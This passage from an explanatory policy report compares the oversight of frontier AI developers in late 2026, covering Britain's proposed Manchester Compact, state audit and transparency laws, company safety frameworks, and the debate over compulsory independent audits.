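Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, on 30 November 2026, and hopes to secure it in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

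Nobody has signed the compact yet, and the proposal does not specify who would choose the experts, what they could see or what would happen if they found a problem. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It has the technical knowledge to write them but depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. Burnham has also offered AISI's help to other countries, which could matter a lot to governments that use these models but have no testers of their own.

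Britain has no dedicated AI law. Burnham's government is putting an international agreement on AI regulation first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One reason for this order is that the leading developers are mostly American, and they might respond to a British law alone by releasing models later in Britain or not at all. But G20 members disagree about a great deal, and an agreement they all accept may be vague.

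### Company policies

Most outside checks today come from companies' own policies. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The best framework scored 35% and the worst 8%. Few frameworks provided for outsiders to review or repeat the company's evaluations.

A year later, practice has changed faster than the written frameworks. Anthropic has METR's team on its premises, OpenAI has published principles for outside assessors, and both companies have promised an external auditor under the accord. Results are still rarely repeated. METR can examine Anthropic's evidence, but no second team has had the same access to check METR's work.

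Illinois will also require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, as California already does, and will forbid materially false statements about their compliance. If a developer's framework promises an outside evaluation of every major model, skipping one could break the law. The developer can remove the promise, but in Illinois it will have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. These rules make promises more reliable, but they also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep them few and vague.

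### Should the law require audits?

Supporters of compulsory audits can point out that companies can avoid voluntary checks. Anthropic bypassed AISI when it wanted to, and any company in METR's pilot could have withdrawn before the public heard of it. The companies that most need checking are the least likely to volunteer. A legal duty would apply to them too, and an auditor with a legal right to see the evidence would have less reason to fear losing access.

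One objection is that the science is too young. Illinois wants audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for the safety of AI models. METR cannot reliably measure the latest models' abilities on its own tasks, and evaluators do not know how much a model's awareness of being tested affects the results. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

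This is a good argument against a law that makes every model pass a fixed test, but a much weaker one against an audit like the one in Illinois. Auditors need access and care, but no breakthrough in measurement, to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported them accurately and responded to alarms. METR caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer this way. Such an audit also makes transparency more useful, since readers otherwise have only the company's word that its disclosures are true.

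The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem than cost. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at the lowest of their assurance levels would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue at most 0.12% of that revenue, not counting staff time and delays. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. If a law creates demand before enough auditors exist, companies may end up hiring people who can only check paperwork.

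Opponents also worry that large firms would capture the system. Big developers can afford lawyers to shape the standards, and a rule that every developer must pay for an audit could keep smaller rivals out. The $500 million threshold mostly protects smaller rivals, but it doesn't stop big developers from shaping the standards. A few large consultancies could also dominate the auditing work and be reluctant to offend their few clients. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by copying the reforms that worked in Gujarat.

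The hardest objection to answer is that audits can give false assurance. A company might advertise that it passed its safety audit when the auditor had only confirmed that it followed its own rules. Customers, investors and politicians may not read further. A law could require the first page of the report to state what the auditor did not examine, and it could treat a misleading advertisement as a false statement about safety. Neither rule would stop people from assuming that an audited company is safe, though they may assume the same about a company with a well-known evaluator in its offices.

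There is a good case for requiring compliance audits now, by an auditor the developer does not choose, and for waiting before making any particular test result a legal condition of release. Illinois has adopted an audit requirement but lets developers choose the auditor. Starting audits before 2028 would be better if enough qualified people were available, because a framework may matter most during the extra year in which nobody checks it.

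### The mechanisms and their gaps

| Mechanism | Force in December 2026 | Who sees the result | What can follow from a bad one | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law in force; signing the code is voluntary | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Fines up to 3% of turnover, restriction or withdrawal of the model | The developer first decides whether it may skip outside evaluation |
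| California's SB 53 | Law in force | The public sees frameworks; incident reports go to the state | Fines up to $1 million | No audit, and few incidents count |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from 1 January 2027 | The public sees frameworks; incident reports go to the state | Fines up to $3 million | No audit, and incident reports are secret |
| Illinois's audit | Law, with audits from 2028 | The public and the state see a redacted report | Fines up to $3 million | The developer picks the auditor, who need not test the model |
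| CAISI and the US federal review | Voluntary service | The developer and the government; some results are public | Private warnings or publication | A developer can decline |
| Britain's AISI | Voluntary service | The developer and the government; many results are public | Private warnings or publication | A developer can decline |
| White House Accord | Signed pledge | The company's board committee | The board should ensure repairs | No set scope, finishing date or duty to publish |
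| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Undecided | Undecided | No signatories or detailed terms |
| Company policy | Voluntary, though some state laws bind developers to their published frameworks | Whoever the company's terms allow | Usually the company decides | The company can change the policy |
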